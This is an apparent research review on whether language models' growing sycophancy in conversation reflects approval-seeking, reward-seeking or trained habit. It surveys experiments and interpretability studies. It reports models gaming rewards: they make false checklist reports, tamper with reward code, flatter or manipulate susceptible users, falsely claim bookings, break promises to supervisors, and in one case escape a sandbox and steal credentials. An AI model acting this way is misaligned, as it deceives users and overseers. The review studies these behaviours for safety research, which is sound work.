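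In the more successful experiments, the researchers supplied much of the exploration. Song and colleagues got their best results on the Game of 24 by telling the model, on every other attempt, to give a completely different answer. The model solved 90% of the problems this way, and 84% when it could choose for itself between trying something new and improving on what had worked. It can evidently make this choice reasonably well when the prompt sets out the options. Monea and colleagues got their results by making the model's choices more random, or by randomly varying which past attempts it could see, and concluded that exploration was the key factor.

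If a model does not explore in conversation, that is only weak evidence that it is not optimizing, since a short-sighted optimizer would not explore either. These results weaken that evidence further, because several models explored poorly even when the task was explicitly to earn as much reward as possible.

### When the score rewards the wrong thing

The models in these experiments mostly improved at what the researchers wanted. For approval-seeking drift, it matters more whether a model will also follow a reward that favours worse behaviour. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this in 2024 with four OpenAI models. After each attempt at a task, the model saw its reward. If the reward was too low, the researchers prompted the model to reflect on how to do better before trying again. The earlier attempts and reflections stayed in the context.

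In one task, the user asked the model to confirm that everything on a checklist was complete. Some items were incomplete, but only a false report earned the full reward. GPT-4o-mini never made the false report that earned it in more than 10,000 single attempts. With rewards and reflection, it made one in 2% of the sequences of attempts, and other models reached rates of up to 97%.

Extra chances alone can't account for the 2%. With no successes in more than 10,000 attempts, the success rate for a single attempt is almost certainly below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would produce at least one success less than 0.3% of the time. But the model received both a reward and an instruction to reflect on it, so the rates don't show how much the reward alone would have helped.

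Two of the five tasks rewarded sycophancy. In one, the model earned a high reward for agreeing with the user's philosophical views. In the other, it graded a poor set of poems that the user planned to submit with a graduate school application, and it succeeded if it gave them at least three out of five. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to succeed at every task except the hardest, which required tampering with the code that calculated the reward. A model can therefore learn in context to flatter a user when flattery increases its reward.

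To study misleading feedback on computer programs, Chen and colleagues took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each, making both tests wrong. At each turn, the model saw one test that its program had failed and could revise the program, up to eight times. A correct program would fail only the two wrong tests, so any failure the model saw for it would be misleading.

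Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs were correct 68.9% of the time at the start and 51.2% at the end, although it kept improving on problems with accurate tests. GPT-5 fell from 82.4% to 71.4% after the first revision, recovered to 79.7% after the second, then fluctuated and ended at 78.1%. GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy the latest failed test, then undo the change when an accurate test failed. A model that treated user reactions this way would praise the bicycle-shop plan after a cool response and become critical again once the user asked for frankness.

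The kind of change the models made gives some indication of whether they believed the false tests. A model that believed a false test should reinterpret the problem and rewrite the general method to match, whereas a model that was only trying to pass could more easily hard-code the answer by adding a line that recognizes that particular input and returns the required output.

For most of the models, the largest group of errors was programs that solved a different problem from the one set, at between 40% and 70% of errors. Chen and colleagues say that the models often inferred they had misunderstood the problem. That looks more like updating on a false claim than pursuing a score. Hard coding was relatively rare overall, but it became much more common in one model after further training.

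| Version of Qwen3 8B | Hard coding | Method bent to fit the false test | Different problem solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| Trained further on accurate tests | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| The same training with false tests added | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |

The numbers count revisions that made a program pass a false test the model had just seen. GPT-5 sorted these revisions, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 47 of 50 cases. Further training on accurate tests raised the proportion of hard coding from 32% to 51%. In a second model, R1-Distill 8B, the proportion rose only from 15% to 20%. So a model's response to the same false feedback can include both updating and something closer to score-seeking, and training can change the balance between them.

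### From a score to a user's reaction

These experiments show that models can use a signal in their context to increase that signal, at least when the prompt makes the signal and the aim clear. Song and colleagues prompt the model for "a response that can achieve higher rewards". Monea and colleagues tell the model that it must answer correctly and should use earlier feedback to do so. A model that raises its score under these prompts is following instructions. The bicycle-shop user asked for an opinion on a plan and never told the model to keep them happy, although saying "I had hoped for something more constructive" comes fairly close to such a request.

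The signal is also harder to interpret in a conversation. A reward of 3 follows a particular step in a calculation, whereas a user's warm message may be a response to the praise, the practical advice or the closing joke in the model's reply. The "Good job!" in Monea and colleagues' experiment looks like a user's reaction, but it comes with a statement that the answer was correct, and a model can learn the right categories from that statement without seeking approval. A user who thanks the model for calling a business plan "strong" gives it much less information about the plan.

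The number of attempts also differs. Song and colleagues' models tried the same task 50 times or more, while the bicycle-shop conversation has only ten turns, each of which changes what the next reply has to address. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a model trained on a great deal of human conversation doesn't need to learn from the context that people generally enjoy praise. It only has to infer how much this user enjoys it, and a couple of reactions might be enough for that.

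The poetry task is the closest of these experiments to the drift in the bicycle-shop conversation. The user says that they will be "really upset" if the poems aren't good enough, so the model has reason to expect that a low grade will disappoint them. But it tries again in response to a low numerical grade and an instruction to reflect. If the same models had raised the grade after only a disappointed reply from the user, the result would be much better evidence that they seek approval in conversation.

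## Evidence from changing how a model is trained

A model that raises its score within one context must have learned to do so in training. Comparing models before and after post-training can show what post-training added. Researchers can also train a model with rewards they choose, then check whether it acts to get the reward or only repeats behavior that earned reward in training.

### Agreement before post-training

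A base model has had no reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of post-training in which a reward model learns from people's ratings. If a base model sides with users anyway, the most likely reason is that agreement is a probable continuation of the text. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested this by giving models a short biography that revealed a user's views, followed by a question to which those views were relevant. The models' answers matched the user's views about as often with no RLHF as with a lot of it. Perez and colleagues thought this was understandable, because people who talk to each other online often share opinions.

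The effect was surprisingly strong, though. A predictor with no information about an assistant should average over frank and agreeable ones, as in the mixture formula, and a biography of the user provides little information about which assistant will answer. A strong preference for agreement would mean the model assigned frank assistants a very low probability before it had any evidence about them.

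In 2023, an independent rerun of one of these tests on OpenAI's models gave a different result. The base model davinci and the newer base model davinci-002 chose the answer that matched the user's views 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, respectively, when guessing would give about 50%. Some post-trained models, including text-davinci-002, were far more sycophantic, but text-davinci-001 was much less so. In these models, sycophancy seems to have come only from some versions of post-training.

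One suggested explanation for the discrepancy was that the original prompts had included the words "I believe the best answer is" in the assistant's turn, but adding them raised davinci's rate only to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's slightly. Counting the questions on which agreement was the more probable answer, rather than averaging its probability, also made little difference. Researchers also suggested that Anthropic's models with "0 steps" of RLHF weren't base models, because in earlier work Anthropic had started RLHF from a model trained to behave as though its prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Perez replied that the 2022 paper had not used this step. The models' training text could still explain the difference, since people agree a lot on some websites and argue on others.

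Newer base models make the comparison harder to interpret. Web text now includes many conversations with chatbots, and some of those chatbots had learned from human raters to be agreeable. A base model trained on this text could predict a sycophantic assistant even though nobody had rated its own replies. It would be conditioning on context, but the pattern it had learned would come partly from other models' post-training. Davinci predates ChatGPT, so this problem affects its results less.

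These tests show that at least some base models have little general tendency to agree with the user, so next-token prediction alone doesn't explain sycophancy. The tests don't measure drift, because each consists of a single question.

### How preference training can amplify agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on human preferences will make a model agree more often with a user's false belief. It starts from the ideal form of post-training described earlier, which weights each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / β). The larger k = 1/β is, the more strongly training favors high-scoring replies.

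For a user with a false belief, suppose that every reply either agrees with the belief or corrects it, and let p be the share that agrees before training. Let A be the average of exp(k × reward) over the agreeing replies, and C the same average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the share that agrees by:

change = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) ÷ [ p × A + (1 − p) × C ]

The share of replies that agree rises if A is greater than C. Suppose 20% of replies agree at the start, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 1 and every correction 0. Training raises the share to 40% when k is 1 and to 65% when k is 2. If only 1% agree at the start, the share rises to less than 3% when k is 1. A model that almost never endorses the false belief before training therefore changes little, even if the reward favors agreement.

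Average scores don't always predict the direction of the change. Suppose corrections still score 0, but one in ten agreeing replies scores 4 and the rest score −1, for an average of −0.5. With weak training (k = 0.1), agreement falls from 20% to 19%. With k = 1, it rises to 59%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few replies that score 4. A reward model that usually scores corrections higher can therefore still produce a sycophantic model if it occasionally gives an agreeing reply a very high score.

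The scores reflect people's choices between pairs of replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that the effect of weak training depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so the reward model will favor corrections on average.

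To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then tested whether this difference predicts behaviour using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a program returns the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and decreased on the others. A model was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

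In best-of-N selection, a program picks the reply with the highest approval score. The model's weights never change and the model never sees the scores, so selecting for approval can make the output more sycophantic without changing the model that writes it. PPO training does change the weights, but the formula predicts only how often the trained model will agree, not whether it agrees out of habit or because it forecasts approval.

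The same analysis suggests how training could produce drift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia allow the prompt to be a dialogue in which the user's stance emerges gradually. If agreement is rewarded more once the stance is clear, training will produce a model that agrees more at turn ten than at turn one. The model could respond to each new sign of the user's stance without considering how the user would receive its reply.

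In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI attributed the problem to post-training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals, an explanation that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite as consistent with their own. The episode suggests that a change in training can increase flattery across a whole product but doesn't show which procedure the updated model was using.

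The researchers also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own prompts. If a prompt contains a mistake, a rater who shares it may prefer a reply that agrees with it, and the person who wrote the prompt is especially likely to share it. A chatbot's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating.

### Learning which users to flatter

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, which were other language models prompted to react as a user might. In each round, the model talked to many of these users. Training then made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. The next round started from the updated model.

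The original model already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the tests, but within a few rounds of further training it was encouraging users who wanted approval for dangerous choices. In one conversation, a chef with a history of heroin addiction was nervous about a critic's visit, and the model told him a small dose would help his creativity. In a booking task where the reservation tool failed and the user didn't see the error, the model learned to say it had made the booking.

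These users all rewarded bad behaviour. In a more realistic version, only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations did so, while the other 98% preferred responsible advice. The model's input included notes about the user's history and character, which let it tell the two groups apart. The trained model behaved badly with the 2% and normally with the rest.

Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant worker called Mateo, who has shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife, and wants to control his anger. Both versions send the same message, but the notes about him differ. When they describe him as independent, the model praises his courage and suggests exploring the causes of his anger. When they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

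Training could have produced this behaviour through a rule such as "if the notes describe a gullible person, tell him he is right", although the model appears to predict what each user will reward and choose its reply accordingly. Training makes flattery more likely after the word "gullible" because flattering replies get the best ratings there. After "independent", responsible replies get the best ratings, so training preserves the model's usual advice. The trained model can then use the description to choose the reply that would be rated best, without predicting how Mateo will react.

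Suppose a reply scores 1 when the user likes it and 0 otherwise. A model that always gives responsible advice scores 0.98 on average, one that always flatters scores 0.02, and one that follows the rule scores 1. Williams and colleagues say that targeting is "to be expected" because only a model that treats the two groups differently can earn the highest reward. They compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, though no attacker planted this one.

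In follow-up experiments, half the users rewarded bad behaviour and the cues were less obvious. The results suggested that a model could learn to target users by an arbitrary trait, by subtle differences in their first message, or by differences that appeared only in their next message. It had slightly more trouble in some of these settings. The setting where users differ only in their next message is the closest to the bicycle-shop conversation, because the model has to respond to something the user reveals partway through.

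These results show that a model can adapt to a user's reactions within a conversation because of a rule it learned in training. The results with arbitrary traits also show that it doesn't need a general understanding of who likes flattery. If a trait has no natural connection with wanting to be told one is right, the model can only have learned the connection from the ratings. It might have stored that connection as a belief about what such users like, or only as a tendency to flatter when the trait appears. If the model then learns that these users have started to reward frankness, it should stop flattering them if it has the belief, but continue if it has only the tendency.

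Some of the behaviour also looks inventive. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped claiming false successes but learned to discourage users from booking at all. For example, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The training algorithm relied on random variation in the model's replies to find better-rated behaviour, so this strategy could have developed over many rounds of training rather than during the conversation.

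Williams and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote in a private reasoning space. Some passages were consistent with strategic manipulation, but passages that made excuses for whatever behaviour training had rewarded were more noticeable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. A model that follows a habit and then explains it could also produce such excuses, so they don't show that the model was pursuing the rating.

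Average scores can completely hide a model's targeting of susceptible users. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored 0.13 and 0.30 on two sycophancy benchmarks, compared with 0.14 and 0.31 before. A study that averages drift over all its simulated users could likewise miss a model that drifts sharply with only a few of them.

### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

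Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed would be rewarded and measured whether the models' behaviour changed to match (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). This comes closer to separating optimization from habit than any experiment on user ratings does. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. They count monitors that watch a model in deployment as graders.

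In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains stray data describing a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. Such examples can reveal reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues argue that prompts can't measure it reliably because models may distrust claims in them. A model that recognizes a false claim as a test might ignore it and do what it thinks the real evaluator wants.

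They therefore taught models the false claims through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treat a chosen claim as true. For example, the documents might describe graders that reward Python code for using list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, rather than ordinary for-loops.

If the model then wrote more list comprehensions, it might be trying to please the grader. But it might also have concluded that users like them, or the documents might just have made them come to mind more easily. To reduce these possibilities, the documents also said that a rival authority wanted the opposite. The rival was the user, OpenAI Leadership or a fictional European Union regulation. A second copy of the same model read documents in which the grader and its rival had swapped preferences. The measure is the difference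 between the copies:

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the rival wants loops) − (share of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and the rival wants them)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. If a model tends to use comprehensions regardless of the grader, both copies might use them 80% of the time, for a gap of zero. If the model follows the rival, the gap is negative. The researchers call the whole procedure Contrastive SDF.

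They applied it to versions of o3 saved at several points in a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three programming style choices, such as whether to use comprehensions or loops, where the model had little reason to favor either option. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI Leadership, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. So the training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

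The same method worked on a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete the task without it. For one copy of the model, the documents said that the grader rewarded completion by any means while OpenAI Leadership demanded honesty. For the other copy, they said the reverse.

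| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a good score on an honesty test might not mean it would be honest elsewhere.

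### Does the grader gap measure what it should?

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's judgment that this model had absorbed the training less strongly. The invented documents did not mention the hacks either model had learned. Learning narrow tricks would not obviously make a model follow a grader's taste in programming style, so the increase suggests that at least the first model had learned something more general.

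In another check, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI Leadership, then tested whether the method could distinguish them. On short Python tasks, each copy favored the authority it had been trained to please, but the gaps were smallest for the copy trained to please the user. The researchers think this copy was harder to train because the original model already leaned toward graders and had learned to rank developers above users. The method is therefore least well tested on the kind of approval that the bicycle-shop user gives, which is the kind most relevant to the present question.

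The main results support a kind of optimization, since changing a model's belief about what earns reward changed what it did. A trained habit of using comprehensions would have produced the same code in both copies. It is harder to exclude a version of conditioning in which the belief affects the model's picture of itself. A model that has read about graders rewarding comprehensions might infer that models trained by those graders write comprehensions, and write them because it expects to be such a model. The contrast with a rival authority doesn't rule this out, because the preferences of OpenAI Leadership would be weaker evidence of how the model itself turned out.

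The models' reasoning is some evidence against that interpretation, because in some cases they inferred the grader's preferences and then followed them. But Højmark and colleagues note that written reasoning often doesn't neatly match the final action. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in ways unrelated to the new beliefs, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated prompts before and after training.

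Even if the grader gap measures reward-seeking, it concerns what a model believes about its grader. The user's preference is one of those that the experiments set against the grader's, and late versions of o3 often followed the grader's instead. A reward-seeking model might therefore become blunter with the bicycle-shop user if it believed that graders reward frank advice. Reward-seeking would explain the drift only if the model also treated the user's reactions as a grade or believed that its graders reward pleasing the user. The method could in principle also test beliefs about what users reward.

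The gap also can't show whether a model values its grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

### One reward-seeker or several personas?

Jan Betley's essay *RL creates split personas* (2026) accepts the persona selection model's claim that post-training strengthens the Assistant persona, but argues that further reinforcement learning teaches the model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context. The essay presents no new experiments and calls its account far from proven.

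Betley argues that if some programming tasks reward cheating, the model learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in situations like those tasks. Training on other tasks tends to cancel the general lesson but leaves part of the narrower one. The model might then cheat on difficult programming tasks and still behave well in ordinary conversation.

Betley's personas have their own beliefs as well as values. If training rewards a model for attacking computer systems and never penalizes it for attacking real ones, the model gains nothing by recognizing that a system is real. It may learn to conclude that such systems are simulations, even though it would judge the same evidence sensibly if asked directly. Flattery could arise similarly. If raters rewarded praise for hopeful users' plans, the model might learn to become an assistant who finds those plans convincing.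 That assistant would call the bicycle-shop plan "excellent" and would believe it, in the sense that a persona can believe things.

Betley contrasts this account with one in which a single persona works out what each grader wants. Suppose training rewards a one-word answer whenever the prompt contains the word "banana". The grader account would require the model to believe that some grader likes one-word answers to such prompts. Betley doubts that the model imagines such a grader, because a conditional rule is enough to produce the behavior.

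But a conditional rule doesn't easily explain Højmark and colleagues' results. The models learned a new fact about what graders prefer from invented documents, and changed their behaviour without having been rewarded for satisfying that preference. A persona that had only learned which programming style earned rewards in the past would not be expected to change. The split-personas account could explain the change if one of the personas was trying to please graders. In contexts where that persona appeared, the model would then be optimizing for the grader's approval, as in the grader account.

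Betley thinks the two accounts may describe different kinds of misbehaviour, and admits that split personas don't really explain why models talk more about graders as reinforcement learning continues. One suggestion in the essay is that "the grader would want this" serves as an excuse, because a model whose usual persona would never propose cheating outright might more easily learn to say that somebody else wanted it. Betley considers this about 30% likely to explain what researchers have observed.

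In a reply to the essay, a Contrastive SDF researcher agreed that this was probably part of the explanation. The researcher added that reasoning about graders also seems to raise a model's reward when the model isn't doing anything wrong, so training could reinforce it simply because it is useful. The researcher was unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted differently, before the results came in, about models that try to please graders, but did not claim that it makes no predictions at all. If a persona can include the desire to please a grader, the persona selection model's usual account of personas fits either a large grader gap or none.

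An experiment at Anthropic produced a model whose behavior fits both accounts. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model they call Hacker-Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew were hackable. They started from an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. The model never made such unauthorized attacks before this training.

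While doing these things, Hacker-Opus often wrote about satisfying the grader or getting a high score. Yet it appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or gave it no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues describe it as seeking reward within the current task and found no evidence that it sought reward beyond that. A single goal could produce this pattern, because a model optimizing for a high grade would gain nothing by misbehaving in those tests. A model with a ruthless persona for graded tasks and a decent one for everything else would show much the same pattern.

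Hacker-Opus would be a good model to test in the bicycle-shop conversation. If it treats a user's warmth as a grade, it should drift toward praise faster than the model it was trained from, then become more critical when the user begins to reward criticism. If it treats only something like a test program or a scoring rubric as a grader, the training should have little effect on how it judges the plan.

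## Evidence from inside the model

Several different processes could have produced the bicycle-shop transcript, so it would help to look at the process directly. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Researchers with access to the weights can read the activations. They can also alter the activations, or delete some of the weights that produce them, and see how the reply changes.

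Each explanation implies different evidence inside the model. If the model is updating on the user's claims, it should have machinery for weighing any claim, and damaging that machinery should make it less responsive to claims in textbooks as well as claims from users. If it is enacting an agreeable assistant, some pattern of activity should correspond to that character, and strengthening the pattern should make the model kinder about poetry as well as bicycle shops. If it is optimizing for approval, it must estimate how this user would react to a particular reply, and that estimate must help determine which reply it gives. If it is following a trained habit, it needs only a link from certain cues to a softer reply, without estimating the user's reaction.

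### Deleting the weights behind deference

Shapira and colleagues, whose prompt experiments compared users with other sources, also asked whether deference to users depends on the same weights as updating from those sources. For each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they collected 512 cases in which the model gave up a correct answer after the user endorsed a wrong option or doubted the right one. They then looked for the weights that made those replies likely.

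The loss of a reply is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a less likely reply has a higher loss. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately:

change in loss ≈ −w × (∂loss / ∂w)

The term in brackets is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. If w is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, deleting the weight should raise the loss by 0.1, which makes the reply about 10% less likely. The weight's pruning score is this predicted change in loss, averaged over the 512 cases, so deleting a weight with a high score should make deferential replies less likely.

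A weight could score highly for pruning because the model needs it for everything, so the researchers also gave each weight a preservation score, based on ordinary instructions and on factual questions with no claim attached. This score averaged the absolute size of the predicted change in loss. If removing a weight would raise the loss by 0.1 on one example and lower it by 0.1 on another, the score is 0.1, whereas a signed average would be zero and hide the damage. The researchers protected the 0.005% of weights in each matrix with the highest preservation scores, then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights that ranked highest for pruning, or about one in ten million.

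The formula considers one weight at a time and can miss the combined effects of several weights, so the deletion has to be judged by how the models behaved afterward. On new questions, Llama gave up 37.5% of its correct answers under pressure from the user, down from 57.4%, and Qwen gave up 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices left the rates at 57.4% and 50.8%. Performance on general tests stayed close to the original. The models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not stopped using their context.

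None of the 512 cases mentioned a professor, a textbook or a tool, but the models also became less responsive to assertions from these sources. The table shows how much the log-odds of an answer rise after a source asserts it.

| Who asserts what | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, the right answer to a question the model got wrong | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
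| Reliable source, the right answer to such a question | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User, a wrong answer to a question the model got right | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, a wrong answer to such a question | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

Deleting the weights reduced the effect of a wrong answer in Llama by 35% when it came from the user and by 40% when it came from a reliable source (a textbook). In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 36%. If the weights had mainly served to win the user's approval, the user's claims should have lost far more of their effect than the textbook's. Useful corrections also lost some of their effect, the same trade-off that Shapira and colleagues had seen with system prompts.

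### What the shared weights leave unexplained

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, with no user opinion in any prompt. In Llama, 38.8% of the 1,000 weights were the same as before, and in Qwen 30.2%. Chance can't explain this overlap, since a selection based on recalling facts shared only about 1% of its weights with the original. But repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, so the source selection overlapped with the original a little under half as much as a second sycophancy selection did.

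The unshared weights might respond to users in particular, because of approval-seeking or a habit set off by "I believe", or they might respond only to first-person wording. If deleting only these weights reduced deference to users but not to textbooks, that would show the model has some machinery specific to users, although its purpose would still be unknown.

It is also uncertain whether the models use the shared weights to assess evidence. Deleting the 1,000 weights also made the models less responsive to users' wishes, which are not evidence about the answer. Llama gave in to 38.7% of wishes for a wrong option, down from 57.7%, and Qwen to 36.0%, down from 73.6%. The weights might do something cruder, such as push the model toward whichever option the prompt favors, whether the prompt cites a wish, an opinion or a textbook. Llama's results fit this explanation fairly well. The deletion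 reduced the effect of asserting an option by 35% to 53%, but it reduced the effect of doubting one, which gives the model no option to move toward, by only 11% to 17%. In Qwen, however, it reduced the effect of doubts about as much as that of assertions.

Shapira and colleagues found no consistent effect on inflated feedback or social validation, which is their most important result for the bicycle shop. Llama's average score for positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems went from 49.4 to 49.9, and Qwen's rose from 42.2 to 47.9. On open-ended questions from ELEPHANT, the benchmark of validation and framing, the averages fell by less than two points from starting values above 93. The feedback scores are noisy, since deleting random weights moved Llama's average by five points. The test could therefore have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a drop of a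 third, like the one in factual deference. The pruning study is therefore useful evidence about why models accept false answers, but it provides very little evidence about why a verdict rises from "risky" to "excellent".

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that agreement and praise look different inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, they used sums and simple facts that the models knew. The user made a true or false claim, and the reply came with or without effusive praise, such as "You are brilliant". They computed an activation steering direction for each behaviour by comparing replies with and without it.

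Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical in the early layers (0.99) and nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 in all layers. Steering toward false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers and changed the other behaviours by about 1 point at most. Steering praise was similarly selective in Qwen but less so in Llama-3.1-8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points and agreement by up to 7.9. On a benchmark of longer conversations, steering toward false agreement made Qwen give in about a quarter of a turn earlier and produced no extra praise.

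The split between true and false agreement is some evidence against the simplest version of updating. A model that had come to believe that 18 − 12 is 5 should be in much the same state as one agreeing with a true claim, yet the two states still differed somewhat. This difference doesn't show why the model agrees. Every sycophantic example contained a false statement, so the direction may only track falsehood, and a model could represent a statement as false while agreeing with it out of habit or to please the user.

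These results need not conflict with the pruning study. Vennemeyer and colleagues could change false agreement while hardly affecting true agreement, but their models already had the right answers when the claims were true, so agreeing did not require changing an answer, whereas pruning weakened corrections on questions the models had initially got wrong.

The praise direction is also limited because the researchers wrote the praise into the replies and did not separate deserved from undeserved praise. The direction could therefore represent effusive wording, regardless of why a model uses such wording.

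Even two kinds of agreement may share a direction in one model but not in another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a false fact with endorsing a user's opinion after first staying neutral. The two directions were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B (0.84) but not in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). Probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, showed a similar difference. Trained on factual cases and tested on opinions, they scored 0.91 in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama, where guessing would score 0.5. An internal account of sycophancy in one model may therefore be wrong for another, even if it covers only agreement and not praise.

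### A direction for an ingratiating character

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for approval-seeking directly. They put Gemma 2 in 948 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts to give it different characters. One agreed out of warmth, one flattered people for social reward, and one was anxious to avoid conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that saw only the text was right 57.8% of the time. But a probe on the model's activations separated the characters perfectly from layer 14 onward.

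Adding the flatterer's main directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour. Removing those directions from a flattering run had less than 1% of the effect of blanking out the layer. The directions can evidently produce flattery, but the model doesn't depend on them, perhaps because it stores the same information in several places.

This supports the idea that a model can represent an ingratiating character separately from a merely friendly one. It doesn't show that the ordinary Assistant becomes that character as a conversation goes on, because a system prompt assigned the character. When the researchers removed the character prompts and varied only the social situation, a probe could still identify the three types with 96.7% accuracy, but it may have been detecting the kind of pressure instead. The direction for a flatterer also need not encode a prediction of the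 user's reaction, since a model could produce flattering sentences simply because such characters speak that way.

### Steering a belief about who is grading

A belief about evaluation is closer to what an approval-seeker would need. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026), a research update from the group behind the split-personas essay, used 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers told the model in one prompt of each pair that a script would verify its answer, and in the other that a human would evaluate it. They computed a steering direction from these pairs and added it at one layer while the model worked on unrelated tests.

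Steering toward the script made the model more likely to let a person die in a simulated workplace scenario and to seek power in text adventures. It also made the model give more answers that it knew to be false. In some of these cases, the model reasoned that a common misconception is often the expected answer in a trivia test. Steering toward the human on tasks with a flawed grading rule made the model more likely to accept a lower score to give a better answer. The model's representation of who is evaluating it can therefore change its behaviour even when the task stays the same.

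The post also reports that steering toward a human grader increased sycophancy on three benchmarks, though the authors have less confidence in this result because it came from early attempts. Approval-seeking would explain the increase, since a human, unlike a script, can reward flattery. But the human end of the direction also promoted words such as "warmly" and "insightful", so it may have evoked a warmer persona directly. The authors favor a persona shift as the explanation for their results as a whole. They accept that the direction could also give the model information about which behaviour will earn reward, but they see no reason why an automatic grader would reward killing someone.

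A reader of the post pointed out that the prompts varied both who graded and what they rewarded, since the script checked for correctness and the human judged overall quality. The reader built a separate direction for each difference, and both resembled the original (0.66 for who grades and 0.76 for what they reward). The contrast between a program and a person who would only archive the reply also resembled it (0.54), which suggests that part of the effect is unrelated to grading.

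The reader then steered with only the part unique to each direction. Steering with the evaluator part changed how far a model exploited a flawed grading rule, measured as the gap between its score and the quality of its answer. The gap was 8 points at the human end and 30 at the script end, compared with 17 and 14 at the two ends of a random direction. The simulated harms changed mostly with the other part, but this is weak evidence because the random direction also changed them by up to 46 points at this strength. The reader did not run the sycophancy benchmarks, so the result most relevant to approval was not checked this way.

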